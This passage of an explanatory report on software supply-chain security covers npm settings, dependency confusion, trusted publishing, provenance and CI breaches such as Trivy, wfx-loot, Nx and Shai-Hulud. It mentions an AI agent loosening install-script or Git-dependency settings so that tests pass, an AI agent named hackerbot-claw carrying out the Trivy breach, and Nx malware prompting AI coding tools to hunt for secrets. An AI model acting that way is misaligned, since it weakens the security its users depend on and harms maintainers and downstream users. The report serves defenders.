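| `.npmrc` | Permission for all install scripts | npm ignores the project's list of approvals |
| `.npmrc` | Minimum age of a release | npm installs new versions without waiting out a cooldown |
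| `package.json` | Overrides | npm replaces a dependency anywhere in the tree with another version or package |

Overrides need particular care because they can install a different package under the same name, so the program's own code still appears to use the original package. They also have a legitimate use, such as forcing a safe version of a package that another dependency depends on.

A contributor to `datewick` can edit either file in a pull request. The test job will use the new settings immediately, which does little harm because the job has no useful credentials. If a maintainer merges the change, the nightly release will use the new settings too. An AI agent could make the same edit without an attacker's involvement. If a maintainer asks it to fix a failed installation, the quickest way to remove the error may be a one-line change that allows Git dependencies or all install scripts,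 and the tests will pass with that change.

### Names that lead to the wrong package

All of this assumes that the developer asked for the right package. Suppose she types `datewik` when she means `datewick`. If nobody has registered `datewik`, the installation fails and she corrects the name. But an attacker can register it first and upload a copy of the real library with a few lines of malicious code added. Her program then works, her tests pass, and the misspelt name goes into `package.json`, so her colleagues install the package too. A lockfile doesn't prevent this, because it records the version and hash of whichever package she installed.

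An unregistered package name can be dangerous even when the user makes no typing mistake. The name may appear in old instructions, or in code that refers to a package its author never published. Language models also invent package names when they write code. Anyone who notices such a name can register it, and an install command that used to fail may then install an attacker's code.

In dependency confusion, a public package takes the name of a private one. The security researcher Alex Birsan described the technique in *Dependency Confusion* (2021), after using it to run his own code inside large companies. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains the cause as companies referring to internal packages by name alone. For `rotaboard`, it would work like this:

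1. The company keeps a package called `rota-calendar`, version 1.4.0, in a private registry.
2. An attacker learns the name and publishes a `rota-calendar` with a higher version number on the public registry.
3. The company's build looks for `rota-calendar` in both registries.
4. It installs the higher version, which is the attacker's.

This attack doesn't depend on anyone at the company making a typing error or choosing to trust a new package. SecurityWeek reported that Birsan found more than 35 vulnerable organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, most of them with over 1,000 employees. About 75 per cent of the signals from his test packages came from npm packages, but this was because JavaScript names were easier to find, and it doesn't show that npm was more vulnerable than other package managers. The companies paid him more than $130,000 in rewards, according to Willison (2021),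 in *10th February 2021*.

Willison also points to the `--extra-index-url` option in pip, Python's package manager. Pip checks both the main registry and the extra one and takes the highest version, though the option's name suggests that it checks the extra one only when the main one lacks the package. Using `--index-url` instead gives pip a single main registry. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* mentions this remedy and adds that organisations had to fix the problem one repository or one build at a time.

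npm has a better tool for this in scopes, which are prefixes such as `@rotaboard/` that belong to one owner on a registry. A company can tell npm to fetch everything under its scope from its private registry. But this instruction is also a setting, often in `.npmrc`, and a new laptop or runner without it will look on the public registry instead. npm therefore advises companies to own their private scope on the public registry as well, so that nobody else can publish there.

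### Tokens, logins and trusted publishing

To publish under a package's real name, an attacker needs a credential that the registry accepts. Projects can publish on npm in three main ways.

| | Stored token | Maintainer's login | Trusted publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the credential is | In the CI service's secrets, and perhaps in old copies elsewhere | On the maintainer's computer | In the publishing job, which obtains a new one for each run |
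| How long it lasts | Up to 90 days | Two hours per session | Minutes; 15 at most on PyPI |
| How an attacker gets it | He copies it | He tricks the maintainer or takes over her computer | He runs code in the authorised workflow |
| What else it controls | Depends on the token's permissions | The package's maintainers and publishing settings, after a 2FA check | Nothing else by default |

GitHub revoked npm's older "classic" tokens in December 2025, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), so `datewick`'s publish job can no longer use the token its maintainers created years ago. Replacement tokens that can publish last at most 90 days (GitHub's *npm security update* (2025)), so the maintainers have to renew the secret about every three months. The expiry limits the use of an old copy in a forgotten log, but it makes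 little difference to an attacker who steals a fresh token and publishes within the hour.

Until 2026, an attacker with a leaked npm token that bypassed 2FA could publish packages, create new tokens or add a maintainer, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains. The new token or maintainer account could give the attacker access even after the original token was revoked. npm now requires a person to pass a 2FA check to create tokens or add maintainers.

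A maintainer's login is harder to steal from a CI job because the job doesn't contain it. But it is the most powerful of the three. An attacker with full control of an account could authorise their own workflow as a trusted publisher. According to GitHub, attackers often begin by sending maintainers fake login pages. npm makes important accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a 2FA recovery code, which gives the real owner time to respond.

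### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange for Python packages, and npm's is similar. For `datewick`, it would go as follows:

1. A maintainer logs in to the registry and enters the repository's owner, its name and the filename of the release workflow, `release.yml`. She does this once.
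2. At two in the morning, the publish job asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow file has to give the job permission to do this.
3. GitHub creates a short-lived token containing claims, which are statements about the run, such as the repository and the workflow file. GitHub signs the token with its private key.
4. The job sends the token to the registry.
5. The registry checks the signature with GitHub's public key, then compares the claims with the maintainer's settings.
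6. If they match, the registry returns a temporary upload credential, and the job uses it to publish the package.

*Trusted publishing* (Trail of Bits, 2023) points out that an attacker who knows the right claims still can't forge a token, because he can't produce GitHub's signature. If `datewick`'s issue-sorting workflow had permission to request an identity token, GitHub would issue one, but the registry would refuse it because it would contain that workflow's filename.

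The system depends on the registry checking the right claims. Larson warns in guidance for registries that the few claims common to all CI services aren't enough for many of those services. Names can also be reused. If `datewick`'s owner gave up her GitHub username, someone else could register it and create a repository with the same name as hers. PyPI protects against this by checking GitHub's permanent ID number for the owner, but for GitLab it checks only the name. npm ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, which must happen within two days. Security researchers also found an implementation flaw in npm's trusted publishing in October 2026.

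A package can have up to ten of these configurations on npm. A release needs to match only one of them, so adding a strict configuration does not limit a loose one. The registry also still accepts ordinary tokens until the maintainers turn them off. If the maintainers of `datewick` adopted trusted publishing but left the old token active as a backup, an attacker could still use it.

npm's documentation claims that workflow credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". PyPI's *Security model and considerations* is more cautious, and more convincing. It warns that someone who intercepts an identity token can use it to obtain upload credentials until it expires. Because the steps of a job share one machine, the third-party action that writes `datewick`'s release notes could obtain an identity token and publish a package of its own. PyPI recommends a publishing job with only two steps, one to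 fetch the finished package and one to upload it. `datewick` would have to move the release notes to another job.

People with write access to the repository are a risk too, because by default they can change `release.yml` to run whenever they like. GitHub can require a reviewer's approval before the publishing job starts, and the registry can check that the job used this protected environment. On PyPI, trusted publishers belong to the project, not to the person who added them, so removing a former maintainer doesn't remove the workflows they authorised.

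### What provenance proves

A job can also use its identity token to sign a package through Sigstore, a public signing service that npm and PyPI both use. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends its identity token and the public key to Sigstore, which issues a certificate linking that key to the workflow. The job signs a statement about the package with the private key and can then throw the key away. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so a certificate service that was hacked or run dishonestly would leave evidence.

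If the signature is valid and the signing system is sound, provenance links the exact file to a specific repository, workflow and commit. It doesn't prove that the workflow's inputs were clean, that the cache was unaltered, that the maintainers were honest, or even that the workflow built the file from the source code. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for signed packages describes a signature as "a proof of access to that identity" during the build. A job that downloaded a finished file from elsewhere and published it could also produce a valid record.

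Provenance is therefore good at exposing some attacks on `datewick` and useless against others. Assume that its normal releases have provenance:

| Attack | Provenance of the malicious release |
| --- | --- |
| Someone steals an npm token and publishes from his own computer | None |
| Someone steals an npm token and publishes from a workflow in his own repository | Valid, but with the wrong repository |
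| A maintainer merges malicious code | Valid, with the commit that contains the malicious code |
| Someone poisons the build cache | Valid, with a commit that contains nothing malicious |
| Someone alters an action in the release workflow | Valid, with a commit that contains nothing malicious |

The last two cases could mislead an investigator, who would follow the link to the commit, read the code and find nothing wrong. Attackers have already published malicious packages with valid provenance. Harness, which sells CI software, reported this in the ChainDrop attack, where the authorised workflows themselves had built some of the malicious packages.

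The first two attacks can be detected only by comparing a release with earlier ones. PyPI suggests remembering which repository published a package and treating a change, or a missing signature, as a warning. On npm, `npm audit signatures` checks the provenance of packages the user has already downloaded. The sample output in npm's *Generating provenance statements* covers 1,267 packages, of which 74 have verified provenance or similar statements. The sample is only an illustration, but where most packages have no provenance, missing provenance is a weak warning by itself.

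Provenance can also become harder to check over time. If maintainers delete a package's source repository or make it private, npm shows an error because it can no longer find the linked source, according to GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023).

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software builds, gives a more exact way to compare records. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

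| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how someone built the package, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build service that isolates runs and keeps signing keys away from the project's build steps | Tampering during the build |

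With trusted publishing and GitHub's runners, `datewick` would nearly fit SLSA's description of L2. At this level, forging a record takes a deliberate attack, though SLSA says the attack may be easy. L3 requires the build service to prevent runs from influencing one another, even in the same project. A release build that restores files saved by other runs seems to conflict with this requirement.

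Even L3 covers only the build, and SLSA has separate levels for source code. The levels also help only if someone checks the records, because an attacker with a stolen token can publish a package without a record.

### The gap between source and released file

People often review a package by reading its repository, but npm distributes a separate compressed file, and the two can differ for ordinary reasons. An author may write code in one language and compile it to JavaScript before publishing, so the JavaScript users run never appears in the repository. She may leave out tests and examples, or include copies of other packages. If she publishes from her laptop, the package can also contain changes she never committed.

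An attacker with a stolen token can use the same gap to add malicious code to the released file while leaving the repository untouched. npm's website lets users read a package's contents before installing it, but GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) notes that this doesn't tell them where the contents came from. Provenance narrows the gap by linking the file to a commit, but users must still trust that the build produced the file from that commit.

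Reproducible builds let other people test this. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Suppose an independent group rebuilds `datewick` on its own machine with freshly downloaded dependencies. If someone had altered the released file by poisoning the official build's cache, the two files would have different hashes. The group would know there was a discrepancy to investigate, but not which file was wrong.

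Two builds of the same source can have different hashes because builds often include the current time, list files in a different order or use whichever compiler version is installed. To get identical files, `datewick` would have to pin the versions of its tools and dependencies and remove the other differences. This may be easy for a small library written in plain JavaScript, but it can be a long project for a desktop application with parts in several languages.

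A reproducible build doesn't show that the source code is safe. If a maintainer merges a backdoor, every independent rebuild will contain it. The same is true if the lockfile lists a malicious dependency or if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. Reproducibility is most useful against tampering on one machine or in one pipeline, which is where provenance is weakest.

### Code-signing keys

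Developers of desktop and mobile applications usually have another release credential, the private key they use to sign each application. An operating system such as macOS uses the signature to check whether the application comes from a known developer. Unlike Sigstore's temporary keys, these signing keys often last for years.

An attacker who steals a developer's code-signing key can sign malicious programs on their own computer and distribute them through any website or email, with no further access to the developer's pipeline. An attacker who only gets code into the signing job may not need to steal the key, because the job could sign an altered application. Removing the attacker from the pipeline would stop the attack on the signing job, but if the key was stolen, the developer also has to revoke its certificate, which can stop legitimate copies of the application from working.

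After attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests, a workflow in OpenAI's signing process for macOS applications downloaded the malicious version, according to the blog Adventures in Nodeland. OpenAI replaced the certificates for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas, and older versions of the applications were due to stop working. The blog says that OpenAI traced the problem to the workflow's use of a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and to the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

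## Incidents that began in build pipelines and shared actions

In 2020, attackers put malware on the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, a program large organisations use to monitor their networks. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. When a build of Orion began, the malware swapped one source file for an altered copy and restored the original afterwards, so the developers saw nothing wrong in their repository. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the attackers went on to break into only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the altered update in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. SolarWinds investigated but never determined how the attackers first got in.

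In 2021 an attacker altered Codecov's upload script to steal customers' secrets. Codecov produces coverage reports, and its customers' CI jobs downloaded and ran the script. A mistake in how Codecov built its Docker images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run) let the attacker extract a credential for the storage that held the script. From the end of January, the attacker repeatedly added a line that sent each job's environment variables, where many customers kept secrets, to an attacker-controlled server. This continued for two months, until a customer noticed that the hash of the downloaded script did not match the one Codecov published. HashiCorp, one of Codecov's about 29,000 customers, had to replace the key it used to sign the checksums of its releases.

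In most later attacks on CI, as in the Codecov attack, the attacker changes a shared tool and collects secrets from whoever runs it. The attacks differ in how the attacker first got in, which credential they gained, how far the attack reached and how it was discovered.

### tj-actions and reviewdog

The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a pull request changes, so that a project can run only the tests it needs. About 23,000 repositories referred to it in March 2025, when an attacker moved most of its version tags to a malicious commit. Each time the action ran, the malicious code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log. In public repositories, anyone could read those logs and the secrets in them.

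He got in by way of two other projects, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks:

1. In late 2024, he sent a malicious pull request to a repository belonging to SpotBugs, which finds bugs in Java programs. A `pull_request_target` workflow ran his code and leaked a maintainer's personal access token, a credential that acts with that person's rights on GitHub.
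2. The token still worked three months later. He used it to give one of his own accounts write access, then pushed a workflow that leaked the token of a second maintainer, who also worked on the code-review tool reviewdog.
3. On 11 March, he used the second token to move a tag of the action `reviewdog/action-setup` to malicious code for about two hours.
4. One of tj-actions' own workflows ran that code and leaked the token of a bot account that could write to `changed-files`.

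Unit 42 concluded that the attacker first targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and widened the attack to everyone else only after that attempt. StepSecurity, which sells a runner-monitoring tool, discovered the attack when the tool detected a network connection that its customers' jobs did not normally make.

The attack harmed far fewer than 23,000 repositories. Another security company, Endor Labs, examined 5,416 repositories that used the action and found that 614 had run it while it was malicious. Only 218 of those had printed secrets, and most of the secrets were workflow tokens that soon expired. Fares and colleagues' figure of tens of thousands of damaged workflows is therefore better read as the number exposed.

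### Trivy's incomplete recovery

Aqua Security makes Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM. Many projects run Trivy in CI through the action `trivy-action`, and a second action, `setup-trivy`, installs it. According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers first gained access in late February 2026, when they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions environment and took a privileged access token. An AI agent, hackerbot-claw, carried out this attack. The blogger Robert, relaying an analysis by the security company BoostSecurity, says the token belonged to aqua-bot, an account Aqua used for automated jobs.

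BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) adds that BoostSecurity's own scanner, poutine, had identified the flaw months earlier and that nobody had fixed it. The company has a reason to mention this, but the claim is plausible because such scanners look for `pull_request_target` flaws of this kind.

The maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and began replacing their credentials, but they didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Trivy's own advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE republishes, the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. The advisory doesn't confirm this route, but the attacker still had a working credential on 19 March. A project in this position has to revoke every old credential before it creates the first new one,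 which probably means stopping its releases for a while.

That afternoon he pushed a tag for a new version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and the project's own release pipeline built and published it. He also moved the tags of both actions. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* describes downloading every `trivy-action` tag and finding malicious code in 76 of 77. *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* gives 75 of 76. Both counts leave one clean tag and differ only in the total.

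The clean tag was 0.35.0. Just before publishing that version, the maintainers had turned on immutable releases on 4 March, a GitHub setting that stops anyone from changing a release's tag. It did not protect older releases. Users who had pinned a safe commit were also unaffected, although for `trivy-action` the advisory lists only pins to commits made after 9 April 2025 as safe, probably because earlier versions called `setup-trivy` by its tag.

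The altered action stole credentials first and then ran the real scanner, so the job finished normally and produced the expected report. On GitHub's own runners it searched memory for secrets. On self-hosted runners it searched the disk for many more things, including cloud credentials, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker had also copied the author's name, the message and the date from a genuine commit. Git lets anyone making a commit enter any name and date, so neither is evidence of where the commit came from.

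CrowdStrike found the altered action after its monitoring software detected a spike in suspicious scripts on customers' runners. The attackers then seem to have tried to slow the response. According to the timeline on ramimac, a security researcher's website, 96 spam accounts posted in the project's discussion of the incident within about 30 seconds, burying the technical messages.

Sources disagree on when users were first at risk. Mondoo's copy of the advisory says `trivy-action` was unsafe for about 12 hours from 17:43 UTC, the time of the earliest suspicious entry in Trivy's audit log. The ramimac timeline has the malicious tags appearing at 22:08, which would shorten the period to about seven and a half hours. The accounts also conflict on `setup-trivy`, which the advisory lists as safe again from 21:44, before the tags appear in the timeline. A user deciding whether to replace credentials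 should assume the longer period.

On 22 March an attacker used stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy to the Docker Hub image registry, according to GitLab's advisory database. Both versions stayed up for about ten hours.

Estimates of the attack's reach vary because they measure different things. *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* counts more than 10,000 workflow files that refer to the two actions, including workflows that never ran during the attack. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* estimates that at least 1,000 business software environments were affected. This figure could include companies that lost credentials without using either action, for example by running the malicious scanner directly.

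### TeamPCP's other targets

The group behind the March attack, which calls itself TeamPCP, also compromised the action for KICS, a scanner for cloud configuration files from the security company Checkmarx. Trend Micro reports that the attackers also spread altered copies of KICS through Docker Hub and code editor extensions, then used stolen npm tokens to take over the password manager Bitwarden's command-line package. Security scanners are good targets because careful organisations run them on every change and often give them broad access.

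Trend Micro considers the attack on elementary-data part of the same campaign. The attacker's comment triggered the project's own release pipeline, which built and signed the malicious package.

Sophos reports that in May 2026 the group compromised a GitHub employee's computer through a malicious Visual Studio Code extension and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which it reportedly offered for sale for more than $50,000. GitHub assessed that customers' repositories were not affected. Although the attack did not begin in a pipeline, it gave the group code from the company that runs the pipelines.

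Attackers also moved the tags of `actions-cool/issues-helper` in May. This action labels, answers and closes issues, so the workflows that call it usually start on a privileged trigger. An attacker who controls it can open an issue in any project that uses it, without waiting for the maintainers to act. If `datewick`'s issue sorter had called the action by tag, the attacker could have taken the language model key within minutes.

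### Workflow files planted in bulk

An attacker with a maintainer's token can add his own workflow to every repository the token can write to, without controlling a shared action. The push starts the workflow, and because he writes the file, he chooses which secrets the workflow reads. With the token of one of `datewick`'s maintainers, he could find the name of the npm secret in the release workflow and copy that name into a new workflow.

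On 18 May 2026, the Megalodon campaign pushed malicious workflows to thousands of GitHub repositories. VPN Central's *Megalodon campaign hit 5,500 GitHub repos with malicious CI/CD workflows* reports a count by the security company SafeDep of 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories between 11:36 and 17:48 UTC. The attacker pushed them with stolen personal access tokens or deploy keys (a deploy key gives access to a single repository). Kowatek's *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* reports that the attacker used author names such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot" and commit messages that looked like routine maintenance. The workflows collected CI secrets, cloud credentials and login keys. One of the files also ended up in Tiledesk's server package on npm, where it probably did nothing, because CI services run workflow files from a repository, not from an installed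 package.

#### Gheist

GitHub responded to attacks of this type on 28 July by holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) provides the best evidence that this works. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for the cloud security company Wiz, had followed the Gheist campaign since 15 September and recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. In public repositories, GitHub had stopped every run they checked, and the malicious code never executed.

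The hold doesn't cover private repositories or the self-hosted edition of GitHub. McCarthy and Ramati found completed runs there, and in some cases the attackers used cloud credentials from the same organisation hours later. The planted workflow gave its own token no permissions, but this made no difference because the attack targeted the repository's secrets. The workflow wrote them to its log in an encoded form that GitHub's masking doesn't recognise. The attacker then downloaded the log through GitHub, so a firewall that blocked unknown addresses would not have stopped the theft.

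McCarthy and Ramati traced some of the stolen credentials to infostealers, malware that collects passwords and tokens from personal computers. Others came from earlier supply-chain attacks, including the one on Trivy six months before. Fifty-seven of the accounts had also been victims of Megalodon. Credentials from one breach evidently circulate for months, and many victims either don't know about the theft or don't revoke every stolen credential.

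#### GhostAction

A similar campaign, GhostAction, first appeared in September 2025 and returned a year later. Its workflow was disguised as a security audit. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) gives counts from several security companies, which differ because they cover different things.

| Company | Period | Count |
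| --- | --- | --- |
| GitGuardian | September 2025 | 817 repositories of 327 users; 3,325 secrets stolen |
| GitGuardian | 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 772 public repositories of 373 users and organisations; 2,577 secrets targeted |
| StepSecurity | 8 October 2026 | 345 repositories, through two maintainers' accounts |
| Socket | 7 to 9 October 2026 | Tens of thousands of repositories, through more than 500 accounts |

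One of the two maintainers wrote the game engine pyxel, and the other was the original author of a database tool that belongs to Uber. The attacker used the database tool author's account to push to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) also gives the count as "hundreds" in its heading, which fits pushes from the two accounts, so the larger figure probably came from searching for the same workflow elsewhere.

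The new version also searched each repository's full history for credentials, including those developers had committed by mistake and later deleted. A developer who commits a key therefore has to revoke it, because deleting it from the latest version of the file doesn't protect it. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the workflow ran in affected repositories, and that Socket had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry, by the time it published.

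#### wfx-loot

The largest of these campaigns began on 10 November 2026. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after the attacker's own labels for the malware and for what it steals. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, describes how it treats each repository:

1. The attacker uses a stolen token to open a harmless pull request, which tells him whether the token can write to the repository.
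2. If it can, he may push a script of about 1,500 lines. He adds it to an existing workflow, has npm run it during installation, or puts it in a new workflow on a temporary branch.
3. The CI service runs the script, which sends secrets and cloud credentials to him.
4. Within a minute he reverses the change and deletes the run and its logs.

Often the only trace is a missing number in the list of workflow runs. The script can also alter the victim's cloud accounts so that replacing the stolen secrets doesn't shut the attacker out. In Amazon's cloud, it changes a role so that any account there can use it. In Microsoft's, it registers workflows in the compromised repository as trusted identities, which abuses the same kind of arrangement as trusted publishing. The owner has to find and remove each change by hand.

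Aikido counted harmless pull requests in 61,764 repositories, from 4,837 accounts. The script ran and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 of those repositories (about 3 per cent), according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* gives a count of more than 63,000, but this is for pull requests rather than repositories, on the morning of 12 November, when new ones were still appearing every few minutes. It also says that the attacker pushed the script to "thousands of repositories", a larger group than those in which it ran.

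Aikido didn't say how the attacker obtained the accounts. StepSecurity found from GitHub's public records that 173 of the pull requests, from 19 accounts, used tokens issued to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company. It had no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and found that most of the activity relied on other credentials. Fly.io reset every connection between its customers' accounts and GitHub that day, according to its status notice *GitHub connections reset* (2026). The notice doesn't mention the campaign, but the timing makes a link likely.

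It isn't clear why GitHub's hold stopped Gheist but not this attack. It may be because the attacker often hid the script in files that the project's CI already used, including ordinary shell scripts, whereas Gheist always added a new workflow with the same name. More than 100 repositories still contained the workflow file that GhostAction had planted a month earlier, and the attacker inserted the script there. Aikido thinks a different group was responsible for GhostAction.

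Projects with automatic releases also published the campaign's altered files in one package on Packagist, the PHP registry, and in one Go module. Aikido advises treating any machine that installed the PHP package as compromised. The Go module contained the script only in a workflow file, which Go never runs.

By 20 November, attackers were also using hijacked accounts to attack other people's web servers. McDaniel (2026), in *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions*, describes a campaign that ran workflows in these accounts to exploit a known flaw in the servers, then posted the stolen secrets in public repositories. The attack ran on the CI service's machines, and the victims could be companies with no connection to the hijacked accounts.

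### What the counts measure

A count of repositories usually starts with a search for text that the attacker left behind, and the result depends heavily on which text is chosen. In another campaign, in which attackers used GitHub Actions against web-hosting accounts, Robert found about 6,100 workflow files by searching for one identifier and 15,000 to 16,000 by adding other markers. Neither figure is a count of victims, because some of the files may never have run and others may have run in accounts that the attackers had created.

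Attackers may never use a secret they have stolen. The theft of a PyPI token for the FastUUID package exposed the GhostAction campaign in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostAction Supply Chain Attack Compromises 3000+ Secrets* reports that GitGuardian found no malicious release of the package, even though the token should have allowed one. But other victims of the campaign told GitGuardian that attackers were already using their cloud keys and database passwords, according to SecurityWeek. A total such as 3,325 stolen secrets therefore includes both unused tokens and credentials that attackers used.

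The counts can also be too low. Outside researchers can search only public repositories, and wfx-loot's script had settings for private ones. A vendor's software monitors only the machines where customers have installed it, so CrowdStrike could see the Trivy attack on its customers' runners but would have missed a similar attack on an action that none of them used. An attacker who deletes the branch, run and logs within a minute may leave nothing for a later search to find. Vendors also have a reason to report large numbers, because these attract customers, so reports that give their method are preferable. For example, anyone could have repeated CrowdStrike's check of the Trivy tags while the malicious versions were still available.

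The affected project usually has the best evidence of how an attacker got in, because only it has the audit logs. But the project may need a long time to understand the logs, and it has a reputation to protect. Aqua Security at first believed that the attack of 19 March was an isolated event. Robert notes that the company's advisories came quickly but a usefully detailed account took thirteen days, by which time users had already needed to decide which credentials to replace.

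Failed attacks are the hardest gap to fill in the records. If `datewick` had pinned `trivy-action` to a safe commit, its release would have run as usual that night, and its maintainers would have had nothing to report. Gheist is unusual because the failed attempts left branches that researchers could count. Elsewhere, the records are mostly of successful attacks. They show that an attack is possible and how it works, but researchers can't use them to estimate how likely a project with a particular weakness is to be attacked, or how much a defence lowers that likelihood.

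## Incidents that reached users through published releases

An attacker who publishes malicious code under a package's real name can reach everyone who installs that version, including people who have never used a CI service. Many attackers steal the credential they need to publish, but in two older cases the attacker gained access by offering to help.

### Helpful strangers

In 2018 the npm package event-stream was downloaded about two million times a week, but its author no longer used it. A stranger offered to maintain it, and the author gave them publishing rights. In September the new maintainer added a small dependency called flatmap-stream. A malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on npm in early October, and it fell within event-stream's version range.

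The attacker had encrypted the malicious code with a piece of text from Copay, a bitcoin wallet, so it could run only when Copay's developers built their app. In the app, it tried to steal the keys to users' wallets. It did nothing in every other project, which helps explain why nobody noticed it for six weeks. Developers found it in November while tracing a warning about an outdated function.

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, took more than two years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and gradually became a co-maintainer. Meanwhile, several other accounts, probably run by the same people, posted complaints that the original maintainer was too slow. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor.

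The public repository contained the backdoor's malicious code in files that looked like test data, but the script that extracted it during a build was only in the release archive, which Linux distributions used for their own builds. Release archives routinely contain generated files, so the extra script didn't look suspicious. On some systems, the server program for remote logins loaded the altered library, and anyone with the attacker's private key could then have run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. When he published his findings on 29 March, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable versions that most servers run.

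### Nx and the AI tools on its users' machines

Attackers who steal a publishing token don't need years of patience. On 26 August 2025, one of them released malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with several million downloads a week. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, explains how he got the token:

1. He opened a pull request with commands in its title. A `pull_request_target` workflow that checked titles ran the commands.
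2. The commands took the workflow token, which could write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only the default for new repositories in 2023, but Nx's repository was older and still had the original setting.
3. With that token he created a branch containing an altered script, and started the publish workflow on it.
4. The script sent him the npm token. He then deleted the branches and the workflow runs.

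According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a security researcher pointed out the flaw in the workflow on Twitter about six hours after Nx introduced it. Nx tried to revert the workflow the next day, but outsiders could still reach it, probably through older branches. The attacker stole the token two days after the attempted revert and waited another two days before publishing.

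The malicious versions ran an install script that collected passwords, keys and tokens and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The script also checked for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script prompted them to search the computer for sensitive files. These tools could already read the developer's files, so the attacker could describe the search in English instead of programming it.

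Kurmi (2025), of StepSecurity, calls the Nx compromise the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way, while Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call it one of the first. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) goes further, saying that developers "got hacked by their own AI assistants". That exaggerates the tools' role, because the install script was already running with the developer's access and could have read the same files without the tools. It also stole some tokens directly.

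The same article reports 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 verified credentials. Nx says the packages were available for four hours, and Kurmi says just over five. The packages had no provenance, so Nx could tell they hadn't come from its pipeline, but npm installed them anyway. Nx then moved to trusted publishing and required a person to approve each release with 2FA.

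### How a package spreads itself

The Nx malware stole npm tokens but didn't publish anything with them. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, automates that step too:

1. A developer or a CI job installs an infected package, and its code runs during installation.
2. The code searches the machine for credentials, including any that can publish packages.
3. If it finds one, it asks the registry which packages that credential's owner maintains.
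4. It adds itself to each of those packages and publishes the result as a new version.
5. Other people install the new versions, and the process starts again on their machines.

If a maintainer of `datewick` installed an infected package on a laptop that held an npm token, the worm would infect whatever packages the token could publish. `datewick` would be spreading the worm a few minutes later, even though nobody had targeted it.

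Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many further maintainers each infected maintainer passes it to. Suppose that each maintains five packages, and that one installation in 500 takes place on a machine with another maintainer's usable token. These figures are invented, but the comparison is useful:

| | Slow removal | Fast removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installations of each infected package before removal | 200 | 50 |
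| New maintainers reached by each infected one | 5 × 200 ÷ 500 = 2 | 5 × 50 ÷ 500 = 0.5 |
| Maintainers infected after five rounds | 63 | About 2 |
| Packages infected after five rounds | 315 | About 10 |

Removing packages four times as fast cuts the total by a factor of about 30. Taking publishing tokens off three-quarters of the machines that hold them would have the same effect, because either change would reduce the number of new maintainers from 2 to 0.5.

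### From Shai-Hulud to Mini Shai-Hulud

The first large npm worm appeared in mid-September 2025, about three weeks after the Nx attack. It published victims' secrets in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud and made some private repositories public. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages.

A second version in November reached about 800 packages, by security companies' counts. Unlike the first, it ran before the rest of the installation, so it could steal credentials even if the installation later failed. It could also register the infected machine as a self-hosted runner, which gave the attackers a way back in. If it found no credentials it could use, it tried to delete the user's files.

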